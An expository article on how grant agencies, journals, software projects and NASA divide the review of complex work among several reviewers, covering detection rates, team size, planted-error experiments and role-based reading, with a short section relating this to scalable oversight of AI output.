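# How institutions divide the review of complex work among several reviewers

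## Why complex work is reviewed in parts

Institutions that fund, publish or build complex things usually ask people other than the authors to check the work before anyone relies on it. A funding agency sends a proposal to scientists in the field, a journal sends a manuscript to referees, a software project has one programmer read another's changes, and a space agency convenes a board to examine a spacecraft design. The review is meant to sort good work from bad and to find errors while they are still easy to fix. One competent reader can do both for a small piece of work, such as a fifty-line program, because that reader can understand every line and keep the whole program in mind.

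When a work is large and complex, no single reviewer has the time to read all of it closely, knows every field it draws on, or stays as alert on the last page as on the first. So institutions divide the review among several people, and how they divide it affects which errors anyone can see.

### Time, expertise and attention

Of the limits on what one reviewer can check, time is the easiest to measure. A typical release of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, contains about 13,000 sets of changes, and only Linus Torvalds can merge them into the official version. In one release with more than 9,500 changes, he chose 112 directly. According to *How the development process works*, part of the kernel's documentation, the project long ago grew too large for one developer to inspect every change unaided.

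Adding reviewers helps, but reviewers are scarce too. During the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, cancelled more than 370 review meetings. Those meetings had enlisted over 11,000 reviewers for more than 24,000 applications, and the agency expected nearly 100,000 applications that fiscal year. *Emergency Modifications to NIH Peer Review* (Reed, 2025) announced that, to clear the backlog, most panels would discuss only about the top third of their applications, which would let nearly every meeting finish within a day. Extra reviewers also have to find time to meet. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) reported that a software release for one AT&T telephone switch could need roughly 1,500 inspections, each with four, five or more participants. It estimated that inspections alone had stretched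 one release from 60 weeks to 70.

A reviewer may also lack the expertise to assess every part of a work, and more time does not solve this. A referee who knows the biology in a paper but not the statistics will not learn the statistics by rereading the paper. Springer's *Peer Review Policy, Process and Guidance* asks referees to name any part of a manuscript that lies outside their expertise or that they could not assess fully, which implicitly accepts that a report that looks complete may cover only part of the paper. NASA tries to address this in advance. Under its *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), the organisers of a review board compile a matrix of each member's primary and secondary skills and can bring in a specialist with rare knowledge for a single review.

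Attention is harder to observe, and the best evidence comes from code review. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 developers to review a change that spanned five files. The researchers put one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last, and swapped the two files for some participants. One bug was a rule that missed a boundary case, and developers had 64% lower odds of finding it when its file came last. Position made no difference to whether they found the other bug, a missing statement that let the program run on into the wrong calculation. So attention seems to fade even over a review of five short files, though this affects the detection of some errors more than others.

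Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real pull requests (bundles of changes that a programmer submits for review). Each additional file in a bundle cut the odds that any given file would receive a comment by about 8.7%, so ten extra files would leave roughly 40% of the original odds. Files further down the list were also slightly more likely to need a bug fix later (61.5% of files in thirtieth position, against 56.7% of those in first). This difference is modest, and because the data are observational, position may not be the cause. Bundles of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, and very small bundles had a higher rate. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may give the reviewer too little context to judge it, in which case dividing work into the smallest possible pieces is a poor way to deal with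 limited attention.

### Who reviews what

On an NIH grant panel, three assigned reviewers write critiques of each application and give it preliminary ratings. The panel then meets to discuss the stronger applications. According to NIH's *Information for Reviewers*, the final score comes from the entire panel, including members who were not assigned to the application. A second level of review follows before the agency can make an award.

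A journal editor first decides whether a manuscript deserves review, then usually sends it to at least two independent referees. Each referee typically receives the whole manuscript and the same list of questions. The editor reads their reports before making a decision but is not bound by them. Under Springer's policy, one referee's concern can be enough for a rejection.

Large software projects rely on people who are responsible for particular areas of the code. In the Linux kernel, each subsystem, such as networking or memory management, generally has a maintainer who accepts changes to it and passes them upward. Google asks for three approvals on every change, though one person can often give all three. One approval comes from a colleague who checks that the code is correct and understandable, one from an owner of that part of the codebase, and one from someone certified in the programming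 language.

To review an engineering design, NASA appoints a board from outside the project's management and keeps its core members together for years. The board examines the project at set points, from requirements through preliminary and detailed design to readiness to operate. It advises senior managers, who decide whether the project continues.

### Ways of dividing a review

In an invented example, a manufacturer has a 200-page design for an insulin pump, a wearable device that gives a diabetic patient small doses through the day. Pages 1 to 60 cover the pumping mechanism, 61 to 110 the electronics, 111 to 160 the software, and 161 to 200 the instructions for patients. On page 40, the mechanical engineers specify that each step of the motor pushes out 0.1 units of insulin. On page 130, the programmers assume 0.05 units per step. Either figure would work if both teams used it. With this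 mismatch, when a patient needs 4 units, the software runs the motor for 80 steps, which delivers 8 units.

This is a *cross-part flaw*, an error in the relation between two parts that each look correct alone. Such flaws also occur in real projects. The Linux kernel documentation describes how changing the form of a core function conflicts with any other pending change that still uses the old form.

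Suppose the manufacturer has four reviewers. In *repeat reading*, all four check the whole design with the same instructions, such as to report anything that could harm a patient or stop the pump. Each of them could catch the motor-step error, but would still have to remember page 40 on reaching page 130. Together they read 800 pages, many of them outside their own fields.

In *division by question*, each reviewer sees the whole design but answers only some of the questions about it. One asks whether a patient could receive the wrong dose, another whether the pump fails safely when the battery dies, a third whether patients will understand the instructions, and a fourth whether a factory can build the pump. The reviewer with the dosing question has good reason to follow a dose from the software to the motor, and so to compare the two figures. The review depends heavily on who writes the questions,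 since all four reviewers may miss an error that no question covers.

Under *division by part*, each reviewer sees only some of the work. For example, the mechanical engineer reviews the mechanism and the programmer reviews the software. This takes only 200 pages of reading in total and makes the best use of what each person knows. But reviewers are also most likely to miss the double dose this way, because nobody reads both pages, unless the manufacturer makes someone responsible for the connections between parts. NASA's *NPR 7123.1D*, the agency's rules for systems engineering, requires project managers to set up a formal process for managing interfaces, partly because work may be split between contractors or distant teams.

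With *division by stage*, reviewers examine the work several times as it develops and apply different criteria each time. They might review the pump's requirements, then an outline design, then the full 200 pages, then the results of bench tests. The motor-step error does not exist at the first review, because nobody has chosen a motor yet, and it could be introduced after the outline review. A bench test would expose the error when a pump set to deliver 4 units delivered 8, but by then the manufacturer may have built a good deal around the mistake.

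With *separate scores*, reviewers read the work as before but rate the pump's safety, reliability, ease of use and cost one by one instead of giving a single verdict. This may stop an elegant mechanism from influencing the other ratings, but it doesn't help reviewers connect page 40 with page 130. The decision also depends on the *combining rule*, the procedure that turns separate findings or scores into one decision. If three reviewers give safety 5 out of 5 and the one who noticed the double dose gives it 1, the average is 4, a good score despite the fault.

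Software engineers had worked out many of these distinctions by the 1990s, under other names. Porter and colleagues classified inspection methods partly by whether reviewers have the same or different duties, and whether sessions run in parallel on the same version or in sequence with repairs in between. In practice, institutions mix the methods. Google divides code review by question (is the code correct, does it follow the conventions of the language) and also by part, since owners answer for their own directories. Some journals also divide review by stage. For Registered Reports, a format described in Springer's *Peer reviewer guidance*, referees assess a study's questions and methods before the researchers collect any data, then return to review the finished paper with a different list of questions.

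### Agreement and detection

One way to judge how a review is divided is by the errors it catches. The *detection rate* is the share of the real errors in the work that a reviewer, or a whole review, reports. A *false alarm* is a reported problem that is not a real error. If the pump design contains ten errors and a reviewer reports six problems, four of them real, the detection rate is 40% and there are two false alarms. Judging a reviewer requires both figures, because someone who objects to every paragraph will miss very few errors but raise too many false alarms to be useful.

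In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors there were to begin with, so the number found does not by itself show how many are left. Experimenters get round this by inserting *planted errors*, which let them measure detection against a known total. Fregnan and colleagues planted two bugs in their experiment, and the results for the two differed on whether position matters. This shows a weakness of the method, because a researcher who had planted only one of them would have drawn a firmer conclusion than the facts allow.

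Another approach is to check what later needs repair. Rahman and colleagues did this and found that files with more review comments were no less likely to appear in later bug fixes. Reviewers may comment most on complicated files, which break more often anyway, so the result does not prove that comments are useless. It does suggest that institutions should not use visible activity as a measure of errors caught.

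Agreement between reviewers doesn't show how many errors they caught, but it is a more tempting substitute because an institution can measure it without knowing the truth. In the example of the pump with ten errors, two reviewers who find the same four and both miss the double dose agree completely, yet they have caught only 40% of the errors. Another pair who find four each, with no overlap, have caught 80% between them. Porter and colleagues make a related point about parallel inspections of the same document, which are worthwhile only if the different teams find few defects in common.

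When two people independently report the same error, it is less likely to be a false alarm, but their agreement doesn't show how many errors they both missed. Reviewers with the same training may well overlook the same things. Reviewers who meet may also agree because they follow the majority, a tendency that Porter and colleagues list among the known problems of badly run inspection meetings. NIH does not ask its panels to agree. The instructions for open discussion in its *Study Section Cheat Sheet* include the reminder that "clarity is the goal, NOT consensus".

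### Scalable oversight

People who check the output of AI systems run into the same limits. *Scalable oversight* covers methods for supervising AI systems whose output is too hard or too long for one person to judge unaided. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) emphasises difficulty, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. An older definition, from Amodei and colleagues in 2016, emphasises the shortage of human oversight and how to train AI systems well despite it. These roughly correspond to the limits of expertise and time. Attention is also a limit. The survey of software developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) links the burden of reviewing AI-assisted code to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. Some proposed schemes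 divide the work much as human institutions do, for instance by breaking a hard evaluation into simpler questions that people can answer. There is little direct evidence on people, however. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known published work on how people could keep up with AI output in bulk, for example when AI systems run experiments and write the code for them. Grant agencies, journals and engineering organisations have divided reviews for decades, and some have measured the results, so their experience is a reasonable place to look. It may not fully apply to AI, because AI systems can produce work far faster than colleagues do, their mistakes may not resemble the ones human reviewers have learned to look for, and some of the reviewers may themselves be *judge models*, AI models that check or grade work.

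## Having several reviewers read the whole work

Journals mostly have every referee read the whole paper, hoping that each one will notice some things the others miss. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how many errors one referee finds and how much the referees' findings differ.

### How much one referee finds

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, tested its own reviewers with planted errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way to organise clinical work. They disguised the papers by removing the authors' names and changing the titles, then planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each. Reviewers knew the papers were part of a study. They received them one at a time over several months, with the journal's usual guidance and three weeks for each.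 Two researchers then counted how many of the major errors each report identified, without knowing who had written it.

The average reviewer missed about two-thirds of the major errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that 607 reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Part of the rise may come from reviewers dropping out, because those who left the trial after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 major errors in it, against 2.67 for those who continued. Reviewers found a smaller share of the minor errors, with Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, giving averages of 0.85 to 1.09 out of five, or about a fifth.

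Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three papers, reviewers most often reported biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns participants to groups. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection caught it, but fewer than 40% of the others did. Schroter and colleagues particularly warn editors not to count on reviewers to detect errors that concern the context of a study.

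The trial's main purpose was to test whether training helps. After the first paper, one group attended a full day of teaching, another worked through a self-taught package at home, and a control group received no training. On the second paper, two to three months later, the taught group found an average of 2.96 major errors and the self-taught group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for the control group. Trained reviewers therefore found about one more of the nine errors. On the third paper, about six months later, the gap had narrowed to about half an error and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's initial performance.

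Other research has also found little benefit from training. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the trials' results varied a good deal.

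The *BMJ* reviewers may have been able to find more errors than they reported. A referee who has found enough errors to justify rejecting a paper has little reason to keep looking. In a letter in *Times Higher Education*, one referee described unknowingly reviewing a paper with eight planted errors for another *BMJ* test. The referee listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller report. But stopping early can't be the whole explanation. In the trial of 607 reviewers, those who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, although they had more reason to keep looking.

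Even a reviewer who reads the whole work may fail to connect its parts. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a study in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a report of a clinical trial. A discrepancy here is a pair of statements that cannot both be true, a simple kind of cross-part flaw. Every reader had both statements available, as the reviewers of the insulin pump would under repeat reading, but the readers almost always failed to connect them.

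Detection can be even lower for a single error. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. The figure comes from an extended version of Nihar Shah's 2022 survey, *Challenges, Experiments, and Computational Solutions in Peer Review*. The result shows that nearly everyone who reads a paper can miss a flaw, but because it concerns only one flaw, it is weak evidence of how many errors such referees catch in general. Even allowing for chance in a sample of 79, the true detection rate for that flaw was probably below 7%.

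### What each extra reader adds

Suppose that every reviewer has the same chance, *q*, of finding any given error. Suppose also that reviewers work independently, so that when one of them misses an error, the others are no more likely to miss it. The chance that *n* reviewers all miss the error is then (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the share of errors that at least one of them finds is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

In the first *BMJ* paper, *q* was about 0.29, so three such reviewers would together find 1 − 0.71³, or about 64%, of the errors. Adding reviewers improves detection much more than training does. The control group's detection rate on the second paper was 24%, so two such reviewers would together find about 42%, while one reviewer who had just completed the self-taught training package found 35%.

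However, the calculation treats all errors as equally hard to find, and the *BMJ* results show that they are not. Suppose half the errors are easy, with a detection rate of 0.5, and half are hard, with a rate of 0.08. The average reviewer still finds 29% of the errors, but three reviewers together find 87.5% of the easy ones and only 22% of the hard ones, or about 55% overall.

| Number of reviewers | Share found if every error has a rate of 0.29 | Share found if half are easy (0.5) and half hard (0.08) | Share of the hard errors found |
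|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 8% |
| 2 | 50% | 45% | 15% |
| 3 | 64% | 55% | 22% |
| 6 | 87% | 69% | 39% |
| 10 | 97% | 78% | 57% |

The gap between the two cases widens because the first few reviewers find most of the easy errors. After three of them have read the work, about 86% of the errors still undiscovered are hard ones. A fourth reviewer will mostly find easy errors that someone has already reported, and has only an 8% chance of finding each hard one. Finding 90% of all the errors would take seven reviewers in the uniform case and 20 in the mixed one. These numbers are invented, but whenever errors differ in difficulty, putting the average detection rate into the formula overstates what several reviewers will find.

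The flaw that one review in 79 identified is an extreme case. If each reviewer has a 1-in-79 chance of noticing it, a panel of three has less than a 4% chance. A journal would need 55 reviewers to make detection more likely than not, and would do better to look for a different way of checking.

Differences between reviewers matter less to this calculation than differences between errors. Houghton reports that the *BMJ* reviewers' scores on the first paper had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.9 errors. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had had the same 29% chance of catching each of the paper's nine errors, so some reviewers were evidently more skilled than others or tried harder. But if an editor picks three reviewers at random, their chance of catching a given error depends only on how well reviewers do with that error on average. Over many papers, a mix of careful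 and careless reviewers will find as many errors as a uniform group of average ones, though their results on any one paper will vary more. When an error is hard for everyone, adding reviewers from the same pool helps very little.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but together they caught 93 because different systems found different errors. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An omission may leave nothing on the page that looks wrong, so a reader has to know what should have been there. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so it isn't clear how much sorting someone would have to do to benefit from the pooled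 list.

Reviewers who think alike also add less than the formula suggests. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI reviews of 60 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. AI reviews of the same paper had an average textual similarity of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for human reviews, where 1 is the maximum. They point out that a second, nearly identical review adds little information. But their measure reflects topics and wording, and two reviews can sound alike while reporting different errors. That may be why Litvak could still gain so much by pooling.

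### Team size in code inspections

Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company, allowed researchers to vary the number of reviewers on a live software project. In *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997) followed 88 inspections over 18 months while developers built a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Each inspection covered a unit of about 300 lines. The researchers randomly assigned each unit to one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers, but ruled out two teams of four as too expensive. They also chose the reviewers at random. Each reviewer first read the whole unit alone, with no checklist or special role, and then met with the rest of the team to agree on a list of defects.

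Two reviewers found more defects than one, but four found no more than two did. It also made no difference whether four people worked as one team or as two separate pairs, or whether two people worked together or apart. Effort rose with the total number of reviewers. Porter and colleagues concluded that cutting the standard team from four to two might save practitioners a lot of work without reducing the number of defects found.

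The result for teams of four is odd because, in the typical team, no defect appeared on more than one member's list. If each reviewer finds a small and different share of the defects, the third and fourth reviewers should add nearly as much as the first two. Porter and colleagues checked where the extra findings might have gone. Members of large teams each found as many defects on their own as members of small teams, and the meetings of large teams turned up as many new defects. But teams of four discarded a larger share of the issues their members brought to the meeting, and may have discarded some real defects.

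Only 13% of the issues that individual reviewers wrote down before the meeting proved to be real defects. The others were false alarms, or concerned style and ease of maintenance. An extra reviewer therefore adds several such reports for each real defect, and someone has to tell them apart. How a team should sort them is a question about the combining rule, but the need to sort them limits how many reviewers are worth having.

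The experiment may also have been too small to reveal the benefit of a larger team. Before running the experiment, the researchers simulated it and concluded that as few as five inspections of each kind could reveal a difference of 7.5 percentage points in detection rate. But the simulation assumed between 53 and 107 defects per thousand lines of code, or 16 to 32 in a 300-line unit. The real inspections found a median of 12 per thousand lines, or fewer than four per unit. Either the reviewers missed more than three-quarters of the defects, or the code contained far fewer than the simulation assumed, in which case each inspection provided much less information than the researchers had planned for.

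A rough calculation suggests how large a difference the researchers could have missed. Thirteen inspections used a team of four, and 26 used a single team of two. If the number of defects found in each unit varied only by chance, around an average of 3.6, teams of four would have had to find about 30% more than teams of two for the difference to pass the researchers' threshold for significance. In the example with easy and hard errors, going from two reviewers to four raises the share found from 45% to 61%, a gain of about 35%. Real inspections vary by more than chance because some code is worse than other code, so the researchers could easily have missed a gain of that size. The data probably rule out four reviewers finding twice as much as two. They are weak evidence that the third and fourth reviewers add nothing, although Porter and colleagues mention an older, uncontrolled comparison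 from IBM that also showed no difference between teams of three, four and five.

The evidence that two reviewers are better than one comes from even fewer cases. Only seven inspections used a single reviewer, because the researchers and the project's managers dropped that arrangement as ineffective early in 1995. Timing is unlikely to explain the single reviewers' poor results. Inspections of all kinds found more defects in the first months of the project (a median of 18 per thousand lines, against 10 later), so the early timing should, if anything, have improved those results.

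The pool of reviewers was also small, with eleven developers doing nearly all the reviewing and six others helping on a unit or two. Six of the eleven were writing the compiler themselves, and few had much experience with its programming language, C++. Random assignment makes the comparison between team sizes fair within this group, since each person's habits affected teams of every size, but it doesn't make the group typical. With eleven people, the experiment can't show whether teams of four would do better where reviewers bring more varied expertise, which is one of the usual reasons for having large teams.

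Who did the reviewing does seem to have mattered. Porter and Votta's *What Makes Inspections Work?* summarises a later analysis of why some of the same inspections found so many more defects than others. The size of the code unit, what the code did and who reviewed it together accounted for 50% of the variation. The number and size of the teams, and how they were coordinated, accounted for 3%.

These percentages support only the modest claim that, among the team sizes a software company would ordinarily consider, the choice made little difference compared with everything else that varied. The 50% reflects both the code and the reviewers, and an organisation can choose its reviewers but can do little about how many defects a unit contains when it arrives. The 3% depends on the range of structures the researchers tried. They didn't compare one reviewer with ten, and the project stopped using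 single reviewers after early 1995. Porter and Votta concluded that better ways of reading would improve inspections more than reorganising the teams would. They based this partly on a separate experiment in which reviewers had distinct assignments.

### Two committees reading the same papers

Repeat reading can also be judged by whether separate groups of reviewers reach the same decision. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, sent 10% of submissions to two independent committees, each with its own reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. They also report that about half of the papers the conference accepted would have been different if it had run the process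 again, and that a similar experiment in 2014 gave much the same result.

The two figures describe the same result. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers. If they disagreed on 23% of all papers, then the first committee accepted and the second rejected roughly 11.5%, which is half of the first committee's accepted list. Most of the agreement was about what to reject. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would disagree on about 35% of all papers. So the reviewers did much better than random selection, but luck still decided whether many papers were accepted. Beygelzimer and colleagues also suggest that a more selective conference would be more arbitrary.

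Baumann and colleagues take the experiment as evidence that a paper's outcome depends heavily on which reviewers it gets. The identity of the reviewers was also among the things that mattered most at Lucent. Each committee in the experiment already had several people read each paper, so having several readers does not by itself make a decision repeatable. More reviewers per paper would probably help, because replacing one reviewer changes an average of many scores less than an average of a few.

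The experiment measured how consistent the decisions were, not how well reviewers detected errors. The organisers planted no errors, and nobody knows which committee was right about any of the disputed papers. One committee might have rejected a paper because it found a real mistake that the other had overlooked, or because its members thought the topic unimportant. Committees can also agree on a paper even when both have missed a flaw. For the flaw identified in one in 79 reviews, if each reviewer had a 1-in-79 chance of noticing it, two committees of three reviewers would both miss it about 93% of the time.

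## Giving each reviewer different questions

Giving reviewers different questions takes more preparation than repeat reading, because someone first has to decide what must be true of the work. It is worthwhile only if it catches errors that repeat reading by the same number of people would miss, and the experiments have produced conflicting results on how often that happens.

### Questions that make reviewers use the document

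Parnas and Weiss (1985), in *Active Design Reviews*, proposed making reviewers work with a software design instead of only reading it and pointing out faults. The organiser first lists the properties the design should have. For the insulin pump, these might include delivering the dose the patient asked for and failing safely when the battery dies. The organiser then writes down what sort of person could judge each property, and only afterwards looks for people who fit. The order matters because an organiser who starts with whoever is free will tend to leave out the properties that none of them can judge.

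The questions come last. According to the summary of *Active Design Reviews*, reviewers should make positive assertions about the design, stating what it does. If the pump questionnaire includes the question "Is the dose calculation correct?", a reviewer can skim the page and write "yes", and nobody reading the answer could tell. If the question is instead how many steps the motor makes when a patient requests 4 units, and how much insulin then comes out, the reviewer has to take one figure from page 130 and another from page 40, and will write "80 steps, 8 units". The designers can then see the double dose in the answer, even if the reviewer doesn't recognize it as an error.

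This question works so well because its writer already knew that a dose passes from the software to the motor. Reviewers busy with set questions may stop noticing anything else, which would make any gap in the questions more serious. Software researchers tested this in the 1990s with related methods.

### One type of error per reviewer

Porter and Votta based their advice about reading partly on an experiment they published with Victor Basili in 1995. They suspected that reviewers with the same general instructions duplicate some of each other's work and leave gaps. So they wrote *scenarios*, step-by-step procedures that each target one class of error. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) describes the three scenarios, which covered inconsistent data types, safety properties, and ambiguous or missing information.

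The participants, 48 graduate students and 21 professional developers, formed 23 teams of three. Each team inspected two requirements documents, which describe what a planned program must do. Some reviewers followed a scenario, some used a checklist, and some read however they liked. Those with scenarios had the highest detection rate, which Basili and colleagues put at about 35% above the others. They found more of the errors their own scenario targeted and no fewer of the rest, so the narrow task apparently did not stop them from noticing other errors. Reviewers with a checklist did no better than those without guidance.

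The checklist failed even though it also told reviewers what to look for. Unlike the scenarios, it was the same for every reviewer on a team and included no procedure for finding errors. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. The scenarios may have worked because the three reviewers looked for different errors, or a team in which everyone followed the same procedure might have improved nearly as much.

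Later attempts to repeat the result had mixed success. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises nine earlier experiments, five of them on scenarios for particular types of error. One with professional developers at Lucent confirmed the original findings. (These are probably the professionals in Porter and Votta's total, though the two accounts give slightly different numbers.) Experiments with 30 students in Bari and 24 in Linköping found no significant advantage for scenarios. With 50 students at Strathclyde, scenarios beat a checklist on a document about a car's cruise control but not on one about monitoring water levels.

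In a 1999 meta-analysis, W. Hayes concluded that these results varied too much to reflect a single underlying effect. Hayes suggested this might be because the American participants knew the formal notation in the documents better, or because they were more familiar with cruise control, which was more common in American cars. The cruise-control explanation fits poorly with the Strathclyde results, where European students benefited on the cruise-control document. Familiarity with the notation seems more plausible, because a procedure for spotting inconsistent data types is little help to someone still learning to read the notation. Some of the null results could also be due to chance, because the samples were small.

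### One role per reviewer

Basili and colleagues tried dividing the questions by role, a method called *perspective-based reading*. Each reviewer reads the requirements as someone who will later depend on them, and produces something that person would need. The reviewer in the user's role writes a user manual, the designer drafts a high-level design, and the tester writes a test for every requirement. The tester also considers five questions, including whether the requirement gives enough information to write a test, and whether a similar test for a different requirement would give a contradictory result. Answering the latter involves looking for flaws that span more than one part of the document. As in an active design review, reviewers would find it hard to do any of this without working out what the document means.

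The researchers tested the method on software developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a pilot in 1994 and 14 in a second run in 1995. On the first day, the developers reviewed two documents using their usual method. Two days later, they each learned one of the roles and reviewed two more. Some documents described general systems (a cash machine and a parking garage), and others described flight software of the kind the developers worked on. All the documents contained planted errors. The developers worked alone, and the researchers calculated what every possible group of three would have found combined.

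| Run and type of document | One reader, usual method | One reader with a role | Three readers, usual method | Three readers, one in each role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, general | 20.6% | 24.9% | 44.3% | 52.9% |
| 1994, flight software | 13.6% | 13.4% | 30.1% | 31.3% |
| 1995, general | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| 1995, flight software | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

In the 1995 run, the gains for groups of three were statistically significant on both types of document, but the gains for single readers were significant only on the general documents.

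On the general documents in 1995, most of the benefit seems to have come from each reader finding more errors, although the method is supposed to work by making reviewers find different ones. The share of errors each reader found rose from 24.6% to 32.1%. By the formula for independent reviewers, that improvement alone would raise the share found by a group of three from about 57% to about 69%, a gain of about 12 points, and the actual gain was 14. On the flight documents, individual improvement accounts for only about half of a six-point gain, so the roles may have contributed more there by reducing overlap.

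Even the individual improvement may not be due to the method. Everyone used their usual method first, so some of the gain could come from practice, and there was no control group to show how much. Basili and colleagues acknowledge this and add that, if people tire during the day, the order of the documents would have exaggerated the improvement on the general documents and reduced it on the flight software. The table shows that pattern. On the other hand, some experienced developers did not stick to their roles (one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do"), which would have hidden some of the method's benefit.

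Regnell and colleagues tested directly whether reviewers in different roles find different errors. At Lund University, 30 students, ten in each role, reviewed either the cash machine or the parking garage document. Students in different roles did not differ significantly in how many errors they found, how fast they found them, or which errors they found. The students found a total of 24 errors in each document, and ten of those were each found by at least one person in every role.

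The researchers argued that their sample was large enough because, in simulations, their test reliably detected when students in a role were more than 30 percentage points better at finding that role's type of error than at finding others. That is a large gap for these students, who found about 25% of the errors on average. It would mean, for example, finding 45% of the errors that suited their role and only 15% of the rest. The test could easily have missed a smaller difference that still mattered in practice.

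However, Regnell and colleagues also published which student found which error, which allows a more direct check. On the parking garage document, a group of three would have found an average of 14.3 of the 30 errors, whether the students had three different roles or all had the same one. On the cash machine document, mixed groups would have found an average of 15.4 of the 29 errors and same-role groups 15.0, leaving out one student whose 13 findings are missing from the detailed record. These averages are rough because only five students had each role on each document, but they give no sign that mixing the roles helped much.

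An experiment at Osaka University seems to support the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*, Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues had 59 students review design diagrams with 15 planted errors. The 38 students with roles found 69% of the errors on average, and the 21 with a checklist found 70%. In simulated groups of three, the checklist readers found more errors.

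But students with a role received only the diagrams relevant to it, while checklist readers received all of them. Students with roles spent 51 minutes on average, at about 10 minutes per error, so they found roughly five errors each. Checklist readers spent 63 minutes at about 6 minutes per error, so they found roughly ten. Ten is close to 70% of the 15 errors, but five is only a third, so the 69% seems to be a share of the errors in the diagrams each student saw. In a group with one student per role, only one person read the activity diagrams and one the component diagrams, which together contained seven of the 15 errors. The checklist groups had three people reading everything, so we can learn little about roles from their advantage. Sabaliauskaite and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 18 participants, in which groups with roles were 41% more effective than groups with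 a checklist.

These conflicting results make more sense if the benefit comes mainly from having a task to perform. Experiments that compared role-based reading with ordinary reading usually favoured roles, as at NASA and in two student experiments that Regnell and colleagues summarise. Those that compared the roles with one another found little difference. In the student experiment at Kaiserslautern, which made both comparisons, reviewers with roles found more errors than unguided readers, but the types of error found did not differ between roles. Writing a test or a manual forces a reader to think about every requirement, and which one the reader writes may not matter much. Extra time may also explain some of the benefit. In the other student experiment, at Maryland, 66 students found more errors with roles but fewer per hour.

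If this is right, an organisation could get much of the benefit by giving every reviewer the same demanding task. Dividing the questions would still make sense when they require different expertise, or when the full list is too long for one person.

### Narrow checks by novices

Journals ask referees to do many things at once, some of which need little experience. CONSORT, a widely used standard, lists what the report of a randomised trial should contain, such as how the researchers assigned patients to groups and what harms occurred. Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, asked whether novices could take over the job of checking manuscripts for this information. They recruited 119 people, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial manuscript. Each completed an online training module, then assessed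 one manuscript using a tool called COBPeer.

The tool covers nine points. Eight come from CONSORT, and the ninth is whether the trial's main outcome had changed since the researchers registered the trial. For each CONSORT point, the tool lists the details the authors should have reported, and the novice marks each one as present or missing. Novices had up to 30 minutes. Chauvin and colleagues compared their answers with the first reports of the journals' own referees, who averaged 2.5 per manuscript. Pairs of experienced reviewers provided the reference answers.

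The novices detected 86% of the incompletely reported CONSORT points (*sensitivity*), compared with 20% for the referees. The novices also raised more false alarms, correctly accepting 61% of the adequately reported points (*specificity*), compared with 77% for the referees. For a changed outcome, the novices had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 77%, compared with 11% and 98% for the referees. On average, the novices correctly judged about 6.4 of the nine points, and the referees about 5.0.

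Novices' objections were more reliable than referees', despite the novices' lower specificity. Novices objected 593 times across all nine points and were right in 352 cases, or 59%. Referees objected 211 times and were right in 80, or 38%. Since 39% of all the points were inadequate, the referees would have done about as well by objecting at random.

The novices' performance varied a lot from point to point. They were very good at checking whether a trial was registered, with a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 95%. On harms they objected to 113 of the 119 manuscripts, which gives an editor almost no information. Many of the false alarms were probably due to COBPeer's strict rule, which counts a point as incomplete if even one detail is missing. The expert pairs objected only when a gap would seriously hinder someone trying to combine the trial with others.

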